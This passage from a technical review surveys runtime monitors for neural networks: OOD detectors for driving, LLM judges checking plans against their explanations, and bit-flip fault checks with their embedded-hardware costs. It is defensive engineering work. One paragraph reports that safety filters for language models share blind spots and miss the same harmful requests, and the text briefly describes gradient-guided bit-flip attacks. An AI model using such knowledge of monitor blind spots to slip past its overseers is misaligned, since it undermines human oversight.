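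Scoring in the latent space can miss details that the encoder discards. If the encoder discards a small object on the road, the latent variables may look normal, but a decoder would leave the object out of the rebuilt image, raising the error. Rebuilding error can miss unfamiliar images that are smooth, such as a road in thick fog, because they can be easy to rebuild even if the training data contained no fog. Ramakrishna and colleagues also point out that rebuilding errors are less reliable near the border of the training distribution.

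On the network with the 75 and 379 ms times, using the five selected latent variables instead of all 30 raised the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, from 0.86 to 0.96. But these variables were selected by how they responded to known changes in the training scenes, such as rain and brightness, and they may respond less to unexpected changes.

### A distilled encoder

Engineers can shrink the encoder by distillation, which trains a smaller student network to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2025) removes half of the neurons from each layer of a five-layer encoder and trains the student to match the teacher's latent distributions under two constraints. When rain or the background changes, the latent variable assigned to that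 property must still reflect the change, and the other variables must not respond to it.

They ran both encoders on the main processor of a Jetson Nano, because the monitored network may need the board's GPU.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 12.4 MB | 4.37 MB |
| Time per image | 131.83 ms | 54.33 ms |
| AUROC, unfamiliar rain | 0.97 | about 0.86 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar background | 0.88 | about 0.80 |

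The student is 2.4 times as fast as the teacher and, unlike the teacher, would keep up with a camera that delivers 10 images per second. For rain, the student ranks about 14% of pairs in the wrong order and the teacher 3%, so Rahiminasab and colleagues are generous in describing the student's performance as preserved. They do not report a time for a monitored network, so the overhead ratio is unknown. An alternative, used in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), is to keep the detector and tune how it prepares its input images.

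### Averaging over successive frames

A detector that averages its score over a window of frames is less sensitive to a single odd image but slower to react. Suppose the score for each frame jumps from 0 to 1 when fog begins, and the detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds 0.5. Without averaging, it raises the alarm at the first foggy frame, whereas averaging over 20 frames delays the alarm until the eleventh.

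Successive frames are similar, so averaging over them removes less noise than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, a detector that raises a false alarm on 5% of frames would raise two in a row only 0.25% of the time. But a road sign that looks odd in one frame will probably look odd in the next ten.

Cai and Koutsoukos varied the window and threshold of the SVDD detector, which applies the martingale to successive frames. At every setting, the detector raised an alarm in all 92 drives with heavy rain.

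| Window (frames) | Threshold for log *M* | False alarms in 108 drives | Average delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 15.12 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 20.85 |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 14.38 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 17.78 |
| 20 | 16 | 1 | 12.02 |
| 20 | 17 | 0 | 13.29 |

For a given window, a higher threshold removes false alarms but lengthens the delay. When each window gave one false alarm, the 20-frame window had a shorter delay than the 5-frame window. This is probably because the rain increased gradually, making each image only slightly more unusual than the last, and the longer window could combine weak evidence from more images. This advantage should disappear after a sudden change.

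A delay matters more when the vehicle is moving faster. The VAE detector with *N* = 10 took 18.65 frames on average, or 0.93 seconds, in which a car at 95 km/h covers about 25 metres. The detector by Ramakrishna and colleagues took 12.6 frames, roughly a second, but their simulated car moved at 0.5 metres per second and so covered about half a metre in that time.

### Language models as judges of a driving plan

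Some recent driving models output a written explanation along with the planned path of the car. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a monitor can compare the two and raise an alarm when they do not match, for example when the text is "change lane to the left" but the path stays in the lane. They used Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters that plans 6.4 seconds ahead. In their tests it produced a new plan every 100 ms.

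Human annotators first checked 150 explanations. They judged 50 unreliable, mostly because the text described something the camera images did not support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Yu and colleagues tested the monitors on the other 100 plans. In 26 of these, the path did not match the text.

The rule-based monitor searches the text for 200 known phrases and translates them into actions such as "turn left". It also derives actions from the path's speed, acceleration and curvature, and accepts the plan only if every action in the text also appears in the path, in the same order. The other monitors send the text and a list of positions and speeds to a judge, usually a language model, which rates the match from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. A lane-aware version adds the car's distance from the centre of its lane, taken from a detailed map.

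| Monitor | Precision | Detection rate (recall) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.41 | 0.35 | 2.1 ms |
| Qwen3.5-4B, path only | 0.44 | 0.85 | 27.2 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, lane-aware | 0.59 | 0.88 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, path only | 0.54 | 0.73 | 2.91 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lane-aware | 0.75 | 0.81 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path only | 0.55 | 0.69 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5, lane-aware | 0.84 | 0.81 | not reported |
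| Jev 1.14, path only | 0.43 | 0.81 | 93 ms |
| Jev 1.14, lane-aware | 0.51 | 0.88 | 102 ms |

Flagging plans at random would give a precision of 0.26, so the rule-based monitor does only moderately better than chance, but it is the only one that fits easily into the 100 ms between plans. Qwen, a small model running on a data-centre GPU, could check only one plan in 305, and the car would have finished the planned path long before it answered. DeepSeek could check one plan in 38. Both generate hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering. Jev is far faster because it outputs only a probability for each possible rating. Its lane-aware version still took more than 156 ms for 5% of plans and had the lowest precision of the lane-aware judges. The times for DeepSeek and Jev include the connection to a remote server, which a car may not always have.

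The lane data improved every judge. On a bend, a car that follows the road moves sideways relative to its starting direction, and a judge without lane data can misclassify this as a lane change. With lane data, the small Qwen model had higher precision and a higher detection rate than Claude Opus 5.5 had without it.

Yu and colleagues also tried raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row, using the lane-aware Qwen judge on 92 of the plans. Precision rose from 0.58 to 0.88, and the detection rate fell from 0.88 to 0.60. These figures imply that false alarms dropped from about 16 to 2 among the 67 matching plans. They ran this test on recorded plans because the judge takes 30 seconds, which is too slow to apply the rule in a moving car.

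A mismatch also doesn't always mean that a plan is unsafe. Nine of the 100 plans were unsafe, and the lane-aware monitor flagged seven of them with every judge, but it also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe plans. Of two kinds of autoencoder, which check only the camera images, one flagged three of the nine unsafe plans and the other flagged none. This is weak evidence against autoencoders in general, because Yu and colleagues used simple ones as a baseline and the sample is tiny. The result does fit what these detectors measure, since a model can produce an unsafe plan from an ordinary image.

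The exclusion of unreliable explanations is a bigger problem. Of the 17 unsafe plans among the 150, eight were in the group of 50 that the annotators had set aside. A deployed monitor has no annotators, and even a perfect consistency check accepts a path that faithfully follows a mistaken explanation.

### Whether the two networks fail independently

The usual argument for a second network is that its separate weights and training make it unlikely to fail on the same inputs as the first. The more their failures overlap, the less the second network helps. Suppose a system receives 1,000 unusual images. The main network gets 200 of them wrong, and the monitor fails to flag 100. If the failures are independent, the monitor misses 10% of the 200 errors, or 20. If both networks have trouble with the same dark images, the monitor might miss 80 of the errors. The residual hazard, as Guerin and colleagues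 define it, then rises from 0.02 to 0.08, and the safety gain falls from 0.18 to 0.12. The monitor's detection rate for unusual images is 90% in both cases, so it does not reflect this difference.

The argument has some merit, because a VAE learns to reconstruct images and a distance network learns to estimate distances, so they may not perform poorly on the same images. In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, input and network monitors also differed in what they detected. Cai and Koutsoukos used the same training data for both networks. This is not a flaw in an OOD detector, which has to be based on the data the monitored network learned from, but the detector still cannot catch errors on familiar images.

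The two networks' errors are less likely to be independent when the second network does a task similar to the first. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports a test in which even separately trained safety filters for language models caught a smaller share of the harmful requests that the model answered than of those it refused. Of 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would if their failures were independent. Image monitors may behave differently, but the cause is probably general: an input that misleads one network often misleads another that learned from similar examples. Engineers should therefore measure the monitor's detection rate on the errors of the network it will monitor, instead of multiplying two separate failure rates.

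A monitor is more likely to fail in different cases from the network it checks if it uses data from another sensor than if it only has different weights. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a network's output with lidar measurements or with a second camera. These are very good at finding inconsistencies, but they work mainly for tasks that involve geometry, such as locating objects. Lidar can confirm an obstacle 20 metres ahead, but it can't show whether a speed-limit sign reads 30 or 80. Heavy rain or fog can also degrade the lidar and the camera together.

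## Checks for hardware faults and altered weights

The checks described so far assume that the device computes the network correctly, but radiation, ageing and manufacturing defects can flip a bit in memory or corrupt a calculation. An attacker can also flip bits, for example with Rowhammer, which accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. When a device returns a wrong result without reporting an error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits, but it does not protect calculations.

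### How one flipped bit changes a prediction

A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, 8 exponent bits that set its scale and 23 mantissa bits that set its exact value. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. For a weight of 0.5:

| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

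With the last of these weights, one activation can become so large that it outweighs all the others in the following layers, and the network may predict the same class for every image. If the neuron's sum is very negative instead, ReLU sets it to zero and the fault may do no harm.

Most random bit flips have no important effect, but an attacker can choose which bits to flip. In *HASHTAG*, Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) ran an attack that uses gradients to find the most damaging bits. On average, the attack had to flip 8 of the about 94 million weight bits in a ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights to push its accuracy below random guessing. For MobileNetV2, a smaller network, it needed 3 flips.

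### Why these faults allow cheaper checks

A monitor can check for hardware faults by testing whether the weights are the same as at deployment and whether multiplications obey known rules. Neither test needs a model of what ordinary images look like. The most harmful faults also tend to produce extreme values, which are easy to notice. When a network receives an unfamiliar image, by contrast, the monitor has no right answer to compare with the prediction.

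Which faults a check detects depends on what it compares:

| Check | Compares | Detects an altered weight? | Detects a one-off calculation error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range limit or quantile monitor | Activations with values from training | If activations shift enough | If activations shift enough |
| Checksum | A matrix product with sums of its factors | Only with sums taken from the intact weights | If it exceeds rounding error |
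| Duplicate execution | Two runs on the same input | Not if both use the same weights | Yes, if it affects the output of one run |
| Reference input | The output with a stored output | If it affects that output | Only during the test |
| Weight signature | Stored weights with an earlier hash | In the layers it covers | No |

The last four do not detect ordinary model errors, because an intact network produces the same wrong output in both runs and all its checksums match.

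### Quantile monitoring

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, built a monitor for both memory faults and damaged images. It relies on the different ways in which these change a layer's activations. A flipped bit usually makes a few activations very large, while noise or blur shifts many activations slightly. The monitor works in four steps:

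1. It adds up the activations in each feature map, which is the output of one filter over the whole image. A layer with 256 filters gives 256 sums.
2. It sorts the sums and takes 11 quantiles, from the minimum through every tenth percentile to the maximum.
3. It compares each quantile *q* with the lowest and highest values of that quantile in a fifth of the training data. For any *q* above the recorded minimum, the result is ½(1 + tanh((*q* − *q*max)/|*q*max|)). If the recorded maximum is 200, a quantile of 100 gives 0.27, 200 gives 0.5, and 2 million gives 1.
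4. A decision tree, which is a series of yes/no questions about these results, decides whether the inference is normal or corrupted, and by what kind of fault.

Geissler and colleagues tested three object detectors (YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet) and two image classifiers (ResNet-50 and AlexNet). They flipped single bits in 32-bit weights and activations, and separately added noise, blur or contrast changes to the images. Only 1–3% of random flips changed the result, so they ran extra tests with flips in the three highest exponent bits. They counted a corrupted case only if it made the output worse, meaning that a classifier chose a different top class or a detector missed more objects or reported more false ones.

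With all layers monitored, precision was at least 96% and the detection rate at least 98%. For YOLOv3, this meant using 825 quantiles from 75 layers. But two to four quantiles from two or three layers were enough to keep at least 95% of the full monitor's precision and detection rate. One of these layers usually had to be near the end of the network, because a monitor cannot detect a fault that occurs after the last layer it reads. A layer in the first half of the network helped distinguish damaged images from memory faults.

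These precision figures come from data with far more faults than a working device would have. Geissler and colleagues also report that the monitor flagged each kind of fault in 0.2–0.4% of the cases where it was absent. Even at 0.2%, a monitor checking 30 camera images per second would raise a false alarm about every 17 seconds.

### Why a percentage overhead does not transfer

On the same computer, the reduced monitor added 0.3–1.6% to the inference time of the object detectors, 10.7% to that of ResNet-50 and 53.8% to that of AlexNet.

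Geissler and colleagues attribute the higher figures to the classifiers' smaller number of parameters. This can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet has a higher overhead than ResNet-50 despite having more parameters (about 61 million against 26 million). The amount of computation fits better. ResNet-50 needs about 4.1 billion multiply-adds per image, nearly six times AlexNet's 0.7 billion, and AlexNet's overhead is five times ResNet-50's, roughly as expected if the check took a similar time on both networks. To predict the overhead on another network, engineers need the check's time in milliseconds and the sizes of the layers it reads, rather than the percentage.

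The figures also depend on the setup, a desktop computer with an RTX 3090 GPU processing random images in batches of 10. A small device handling one image at a time could give quite different percentages. The time is the sum of CPU and GPU time per image, which is not the latency because the two processors can work simultaneously.

### Range limits and other activation checks

A range limit is simpler than a quantile monitor. Engineers record the highest activation in each layer on fault-free data, and the monitor raises an alarm or reduces the value when an activation exceeds that maximum. This resembles a box monitor with one interval per layer instead of one per neuron. It takes about one comparison per activation, which can often be done in the same step as ReLU. The limit catches the enormous values produced by flips in high exponent bits, but it misses faults that leave all activations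 within the usual range, such as many sign or mantissa flips.

*Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that instead monitors the share of neurons that are on in each layer. It gives a warning if the share is too far from the layer's average, for example by more than three standard deviations. It can therefore detect a fault that switches many neurons on or off without making any activation extreme. On AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, it typically caught more than 96% of faults.

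The detection rate can depend heavily on whether one counts wrong predictions or faults. In *DOC*, Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025) injected 4,160 lasting bit faults into the weights of ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR10. Their monitor adds up a layer's activations and raises an alarm if the sum is more than six standard deviations above its mean. It caught 98.53% of the wrong predictions that the faults caused, but only 17.22% of the faults that could cause one. A few faults probably account for nearly all the errors, because flipping a high exponent bit spoils the predictions for most images. The other faults spoil only an occasional prediction, but they stay in memory until someone reloads the weights.

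To detect hardware faults and altered weights, the monitor measures the gap between the two highest logits. If the gap is small, the device also runs a few stored test images and compares the predictions with those of the intact network.

| Test images | Wrong predictions caught | Harmful faults caught | Average added forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.53% | 17.22% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% | 0.06 |
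| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% | 0.28 |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% | 1.16 |

The averages are low because only about 5.5% of images trigger a test. With five test images, an image that triggers a test requires six forward passes, so a 10 ms network takes 60 ms. Turco and colleagues also leave out the time for adding up the activations, which the quantile results suggest could be significant on a network this small.

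For language models, the review *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a monitor that compares activations with recorded profiles and repeats part of the inference after an alarm. According to the review, it suppresses up to 95.33% of silent corruptions with an average overhead of 4.12%. The suppression figure is a best case and the overhead is an average, so they may not describe the same setting.

### Checksums on matrix products

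Most of a network's arithmetic consists of matrix products, and a matrix product has a property that makes it easy to check. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs *A* by the weights *B*:

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* (inputs) | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 4, 6 |
| *B* (weights) | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | – |
| *C* = *AB* | 19, 22 | 43, 50 | 62, 72 |

Multiplying the column sums of *A* by *B* gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, the same as the column sums of *C*. If a flipped bit turns the 22 into 86, the second column of *C* adds up to 136 instead of 72, and the monitor raises an alarm. Two errors in the same column can cancel out, but this is unlikely.

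This checksum does not detect a weight that was altered before the multiplication. If the 6 in *B* becomes 70, the second column of *C* becomes 86 and 242, which add up to 328. The checksum is also 328 (4 × 70 + 6 × 8), so there is no alarm, because the device multiplied correctly but used the wrong weight. Engineers can detect the change by storing the row sums of the intact weights, 11 and 15, before deployment. The first row of *C* should then add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, but it adds up to 105.

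With *m* rows of inputs, the column check adds about 1/*m* as many multiply-adds as the product, or 0.4% for 256 rows. When a language model generates a single answer token by token, there is only one row, so the check repeats the whole product. Stored row sums avoid this because they add only one output column.

Floating-point rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the monitor needs a threshold. The classical formula breaks down in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models that has 8 exponent bits and only 7 mantissa bits. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, therefore measured rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a Tesla T4 GPU. He extrapolated from these to a threshold that should give one false alarm per million products. (A language model with 225 such products per forward pass would then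 raise one about every 4,400 passes.) He then flipped bits in the finished products, with 200 trials for each case:

| Flipped bits | Detected, one flip | Detected, four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% | 100% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% | 98% |
| Sign bit | 78% | 100% |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 5% | 12% |
| Lower three mantissa bits | 0% | 0% |

The detection rate for single exponent flips was 76% overall, below the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. If every bit is equally likely to flip, the table implies a detection rate of 44% for single flips. Many of the missed flips are small and may not affect a network's predictions, but the experiment can't show how many would affect them because it used random matrices instead of a network.

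Khosla also found a bug in his own analysis that other monitors may share. Some flips made the checksum difference infinite or undefined, and his program did not count these as alarms, which lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points. A comparison with NaN ("not a number") is always false, so a program has to test for it separately. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) also counts flips that produce NaN among the faults its checksum misses.

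Integer arithmetic has no rounding, so the checksums match exactly when there is no fault. *ReaLM* (2025), a design for language-model accelerators, instead uses its threshold to ignore errors that the model can tolerate. Its checking circuits add 1.42% to chip area and 1.79% to power use, but these figures don't measure inference time.

### Norm limits, a cheaper test of the same products

*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) replaces the checksum with an upper limit on the output. No entry of *C* can be larger than the length of the longest row of *A* times the length of the longest column of *B*. In the example, these lengths are √(3² + 4²) = 5 and √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the limit is 50 and an output of 86 raises an alarm. If the 22 becomes 30 instead, only the checksum detects the error.

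Altenbernd and colleagues tested both methods on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, running in bfloat16 on L40S GPUs. In each run, they flipped one bit position in 1, 2, 64 or 256 outputs of a layer and compared the generated text with that of a fault-free run. Most faults did not change the text. The norm limit's detection rate averaged 99% of the checksum's, and neither method raised a false alarm. Checksums added 6–13% to inference time, while the norm limit added less than 5%, and almost nothing on the larger models. But they timed the threshold calculation separately, in unoptimised code, so a complete monitor would take longer.

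The norm limit did much worse on the router of Mixtral-8x7B, where it had only 55% of the checksum's detection rate. The router sends each token to a few of the model's subnetworks, which it chooses by comparing scores, so a small error can change the choice without making any score unusually large.

Either method can miss a small error that later grows. Language models store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache, and a corrupted entry affects every token that follows. The layers then multiply the corrupted values correctly, so later checks pass.

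Faults in real machines may also be harder to detect than injected ones. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on production machines known to be faulty. According to Khosla, their checksums missed the corruption on 14 of 15 machines, apparently because the errors were small compared with the matrices. These tests used 32-bit numbers, so the problem isn't limited to bfloat16. Ma and colleagues also noticed that one machine made errors far less often when they paused to inspect each part of the computation, probably because it was then less busy, so a slow monitor might itself change the fault rate.

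The checks for language-model training in *TrainSDC* (2026) also detected larger corruptions more often. They caught 41–43% of injected faults that altered 10 values and 78–86% of those that altered 100,000, and raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

### Running the computation twice

Duplicate execution runs the same input twice and compares the outputs. Its overhead ratio is 1, or 2 if the device runs the input three times and takes the majority result. It catches one-off calculation errors of any size as long as the two outputs differ and the program is deterministic. A lasting fault in a shared weight or circuit can affect both runs equally, so the comparison can miss it. Separate processors with separate copies of the weights avoid this but need twice the hardware.

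Repeating only the most vulnerable parts takes less time. Turco and colleagues describe an earlier method that duplicates selected filters and repeats selected inferences. It caught up to 99.78% of the faulty inferences that led to wrong predictions and added 20–90% overhead, depending on the network.

In language models, an error in the first generated token can cause errors in all the tokens that follow. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, propose generating this token twice before continuing. The second attempt reuses the cached results for the prompt, so it takes only one extra step, for the last prompt token. The device compares the two tokens, and a mismatch points to a fault. Huang, Di and Li list this check among four low-overhead measures that need only software changes. It cannot detect an error in the cache, which both attempts share, or one that occurs later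 in the answer.

To detect lasting faults, Köylü and colleagues run a fixed reference image at regular intervals and compare all 1,000 output values with stored ones. Comparing the values instead of just the predicted class reveals many faults that do not change the class. Each test takes one forward pass, so testing after every 100 images gives an overhead ratio of 0.01. At 30 images per second, however, a fault may then go unnoticed for more than three seconds.

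### Hash signatures of the weights

A signature check needs no input. Before deployment, engineers compute a short code, called a hash, from the weights of a layer. The device later recomputes the hash and raises an alarm if it has changed. Unchanged weights always give the same hash, so an alarm means the weights have changed, although the change may be harmless.

HASHTAG uses the Pearson hash, which relies on a table *T* containing the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. Starting from a fixed value, it processes the 8-bit weights one after another:

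new hash = *T*[old hash XOR weight]

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Different inputs to *T* always give different outputs, so changing exactly one weight always changes the hash. If several weights in the layer change, a later change can undo the effect of an earlier one, with a probability of 1/256 (0.4%).

To save time, HASHTAG checks only the layers that an attacker would most likely target. Javaheripi and Koushanfar estimate how much the loss would rise if each weight changed sign, and rank the layers by their five most sensitive weights. They attacked each of six networks 50 times and detected every attack while monitoring one to five layers. With 50 attacks per network, the true detection rate for each could still be as low as about 94%. They also seem to have used the standard attack, which isn't designed to avoid the monitored layers.

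They measured these times on a Jetson TX2, a small embedded board:

| Network | Layers checked | Network on GPU | Hash check | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 2 | 59.4 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.002 |
| VGG11 | 1 | 110.7 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.001 |
| MobileNetV2 | 5 | 182.2 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.001 |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 198.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 0.004 |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 229.7 ms | 1.8 ms | 0.008 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 240.7 ms | 1.3 ms | 0.005 |

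The forward passes are surprisingly slow. ResNet-18 takes 198.5 ms, or about 9 billion multiply-adds per second, which is a small fraction of what the board's GPU can do, unless the time covers a whole batch. If better software cut the time to 20 ms, the same hash check would have a ratio of 0.035, which is still low but nine or ten times the ratio in the table.

The same problem affects the comparison with RADAR, an earlier method that stores checksums for groups of weights in every layer. For ResNet-18, the reported overhead is 1.83% for RADAR and 0.01% for HASHTAG, and RADAR detected 96.2% of the flipped bits while HASHTAG detected all of them. These figures do not establish that HASHTAG is 180 times as fast, because RADAR's come from its own paper and HASHTAG's overhead is relative to a forward pass that took 20.9 seconds on the board's main processor. HASHTAG's check therefore took about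 2 ms, which would be 0.4% of a half-second forward pass. HASHTAG also covered only 7 of the 21 layers in this test.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar left out random flips because these rarely reduce accuracy. Radiation and ageing are no more likely to flip bits in sensitive layers than in others, so a signature that covers only some layers misses every such flip in the rest. Parity can cover every weight. One bit per weight records whether the number of ones is odd or even, which reveals a single flip but not two in the same weight. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) applies parity to vision transformers without extra memory.

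Some monitors detect altered weights from the behaviour of the hardware. *BARE-AI* (2026) uses performance monitors built into the chip. Its detection accuracy for bit flips was above 97% for convolutional networks, 93% for the vision transformer ViT-B and 74% for BERT-Large, a language model. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) measures power consumption, and was tested on a microcontroller running four small networks. The method works even when the manufacturer keeps the weights secret. In 1,600 test cases, it detected every altered model without a false alarm, but each decision needed measurements from five inferences, so the network could make several wrong predictions before the alarm.

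## Measurements on embedded hardware

Engineers can count a check's multiply-adds before building it, but they can't predict from that count how long the check will take on an embedded device or whether it will fit in memory. These devices include Jetson boards (small NVIDIA computers with a GPU), microcontrollers with less than 1 MB of working memory, and FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task).

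### Thirteen OOD detectors on a 2 GB Jetson Nano

In a 2023 benchmark, researchers timed 13 OOD detectors on a workstation and on a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory. They ran each detector on the CPU alone and then with the GPU. Earlier sections explain ten of them: maximum softmax, maximum logit, energy, ReAct, ViM, nearest neighbour, Mahalanobis, ODIN, GradNorm and Gram. The other three work from a single forward pass. KL matching compares the softmax values with typical values for each class, DICE recomputes the logits from only the most important weights, and OpenMax adds an "unknown" class based on distances from the class averages.

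The researchers used LeNet, an early convolutional network with only a few layers, to classify MNIST digits, and ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR10 photographs. The near-OOD images for the digits were letters and clothing, and the far-OOD images included textures and scenes. The Mahalanobis detector was the version that perturbs the input, applied to three layers. These detectors were the slowest:

| Network | Processor | Slowest detectors |
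|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Both CPUs | Mahalanobis, ODIN, Gram |
| LeNet | Both GPUs | Gram, GradNorm, nearest neighbour |
| ResNet-18 | Both CPUs | Mahalanobis, ODIN |
| ResNet-18 | Jetson GPU | Mahalanobis, ODIN |
| ResNet-18 | Workstation GPU | Gram, Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour |

On the Jetson's CPU with LeNet, Gram took 78.9% of the total time, an overhead ratio of 0.789/0.211, or about 3.7 forward passes. LeNet is so small that multiplying its activations together takes longer than running it. Most detectors took a smaller share of the time with ResNet-18, because its forward pass is much longer. For ODIN and Mahalanobis, the share fell less because they repeat the network's computation.

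Gram is missing from the Jetson results for ResNet-18 because it ran out of memory. The board's 2 GB also has to hold the operating system, the network and the data for the GPU. A Gram matrix for a layer with 512 channels takes about 1 MB, so the matrices for five powers and a batch of 32 images take 168 MB for that layer alone, if the program keeps them all in memory at once. Processing one image at a time would reduce this to 5 MB, so Gram might fit on the board with a different program.

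No detector was consistently both faster and more reliable than all the others, and slower detectors did not reliably have a higher AUROC. With the digits, Gram had the highest AUROC for far-OOD images but the lowest for near-OOD images, and it was the slowest detector on the GPUs in both tests. Mahalanobis had the highest AUROC for near-OOD images with the digits. With CIFAR10, its near-OOD AUROC was only average, although it was the slowest detector on both CPUs.

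The researchers recommend maximum softmax, maximum logit, energy, ViM and ReAct as safe choices because all five were fast and had fairly high AUROCs. They should also be fast on other networks, since they add so little arithmetic. The AUROCs are a less reliable guide, because Krumpl and colleagues found in 2026 that detector results vary greatly even between networks of the same design, and because the benchmark measured the detection of OOD inputs instead of model errors.

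### Why a GPU can raise the overhead ratio

When the forward pass moved to the GPU, most detectors took a larger share of the total time because many of them still ran partly or fully on the CPU. With LeNet, that share was close to 100% in some cases.

In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, Swami and Chougule (2026) ran MobileNetV2 on a Jetson Orin Nano, a newer board. One image took 171 ms on the CPU and 1.23 ms on the GPU, where they also used 16-bit numbers and more heavily optimised software. A check that takes 1 ms on the CPU would have an overhead ratio of 0.006 if the network also ran on the CPU and 0.81 if it ran on the GPU. The whole system would still be far faster with the GPU, at about 2.2 ms instead of 172 ms, so a high ratio alone is not a reason to avoid the GPU.

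ODIN and Mahalanobis gained the most from the GPU because it also speeds up their extra passes. With LeNet, neither was among the three slowest detectors on the GPU. The nearest-neighbour search gained little on either machine, although its software supported the GPU. GradNorm was one of the slowest detectors on the GPUs with LeNet. A formula can compute it with very little arithmetic, but the benchmark program switched between the CPU and GPU instead.

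All 13 detectors were Python programs. For use in a product, engineers would normally compile the network and rewrite the scoring code in a faster language such as C++. This should speed up the simple scores, but software built only for inference often cannot compute gradients, which ODIN needs.

The researchers calculated the benchmark's times by dividing the time for the whole test set by the number of images, using batches of 128 for LeNet and 32 for ResNet-18, so these times also do not measure the latency of a single input. If the result is 1 ms per image with batches of 32, each batch takes 32 ms, and an image processed alone could take anything from 1 ms to about 32 ms. Batching also spreads fixed delays over many images. A routine that needs 0.32 ms to start adds 0.01 ms per image in a batch of 32, but 0.32 ms per image when a camera delivers images one at a time.

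### Smaller inputs and fewer bits

A detector with its own network gives engineers more to adjust. In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) adapted two autoencoder detectors to two small robots, one with a 2 GB Jetson Nano and the other with a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Coral Edge TPU, a small accelerator for 8-bit networks. The β-VAE detector follows a design by Ramakrishna and colleagues and detects unusual rain and brightness. The other detects rain and snow from optical flow, the apparent motion of pixels between successive frames.

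A genetic algorithm tried different image sizes and resizing methods, and kept varying the most successful combinations. It ranked them by the harmonic mean of the AUROCs for the two kinds of unusual image, which is low if either AUROC is low. For example, the β-VAE detector with 26 × 26 colour images had an AUROC of 0.823 for brightness but only 0.5 for rain, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.62. Raindrops probably disappear in an image that small, although it still shows how bright the scene is.

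Yuhas and colleagues then quantized the detectors, which means storing their numbers with fewer bits. In an 8-bit format, each weight becomes one of 256 integers, which a common scale factor converts back to an approximate weight. With a scale of 1/127, a weight of 0.3 is stored as 38, which stands for 0.299. The weights then take a quarter of the memory of 32-bit numbers. The harmonic means of the AUROCs were:

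| Detector | Input | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 224 × 224, colour (original) | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.836 |
| β-VAE | 86 × 86, grey | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| β-VAE | 29 × 29, grey | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| Optical flow | 120 × 160 (original) | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.979 |
| Optical flow | 96 × 128 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Optical flow | 48 × 64 | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.904 |

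Yuhas and colleagues report that the response time fell by 37.5% for the β-VAE detector, with a relative AUROC loss of 3.5%, and by 51.2% for the optical-flow detector, with a relative loss of 0.7%. Based on the AUROC values in the table, the β-VAE result probably belongs to the unquantized 29 × 29 version with 32-bit numbers, where AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.802. The optical-flow result probably belongs to the 8-bit version with 96 × 128 images, where it fell from 0.997 to 0.990.

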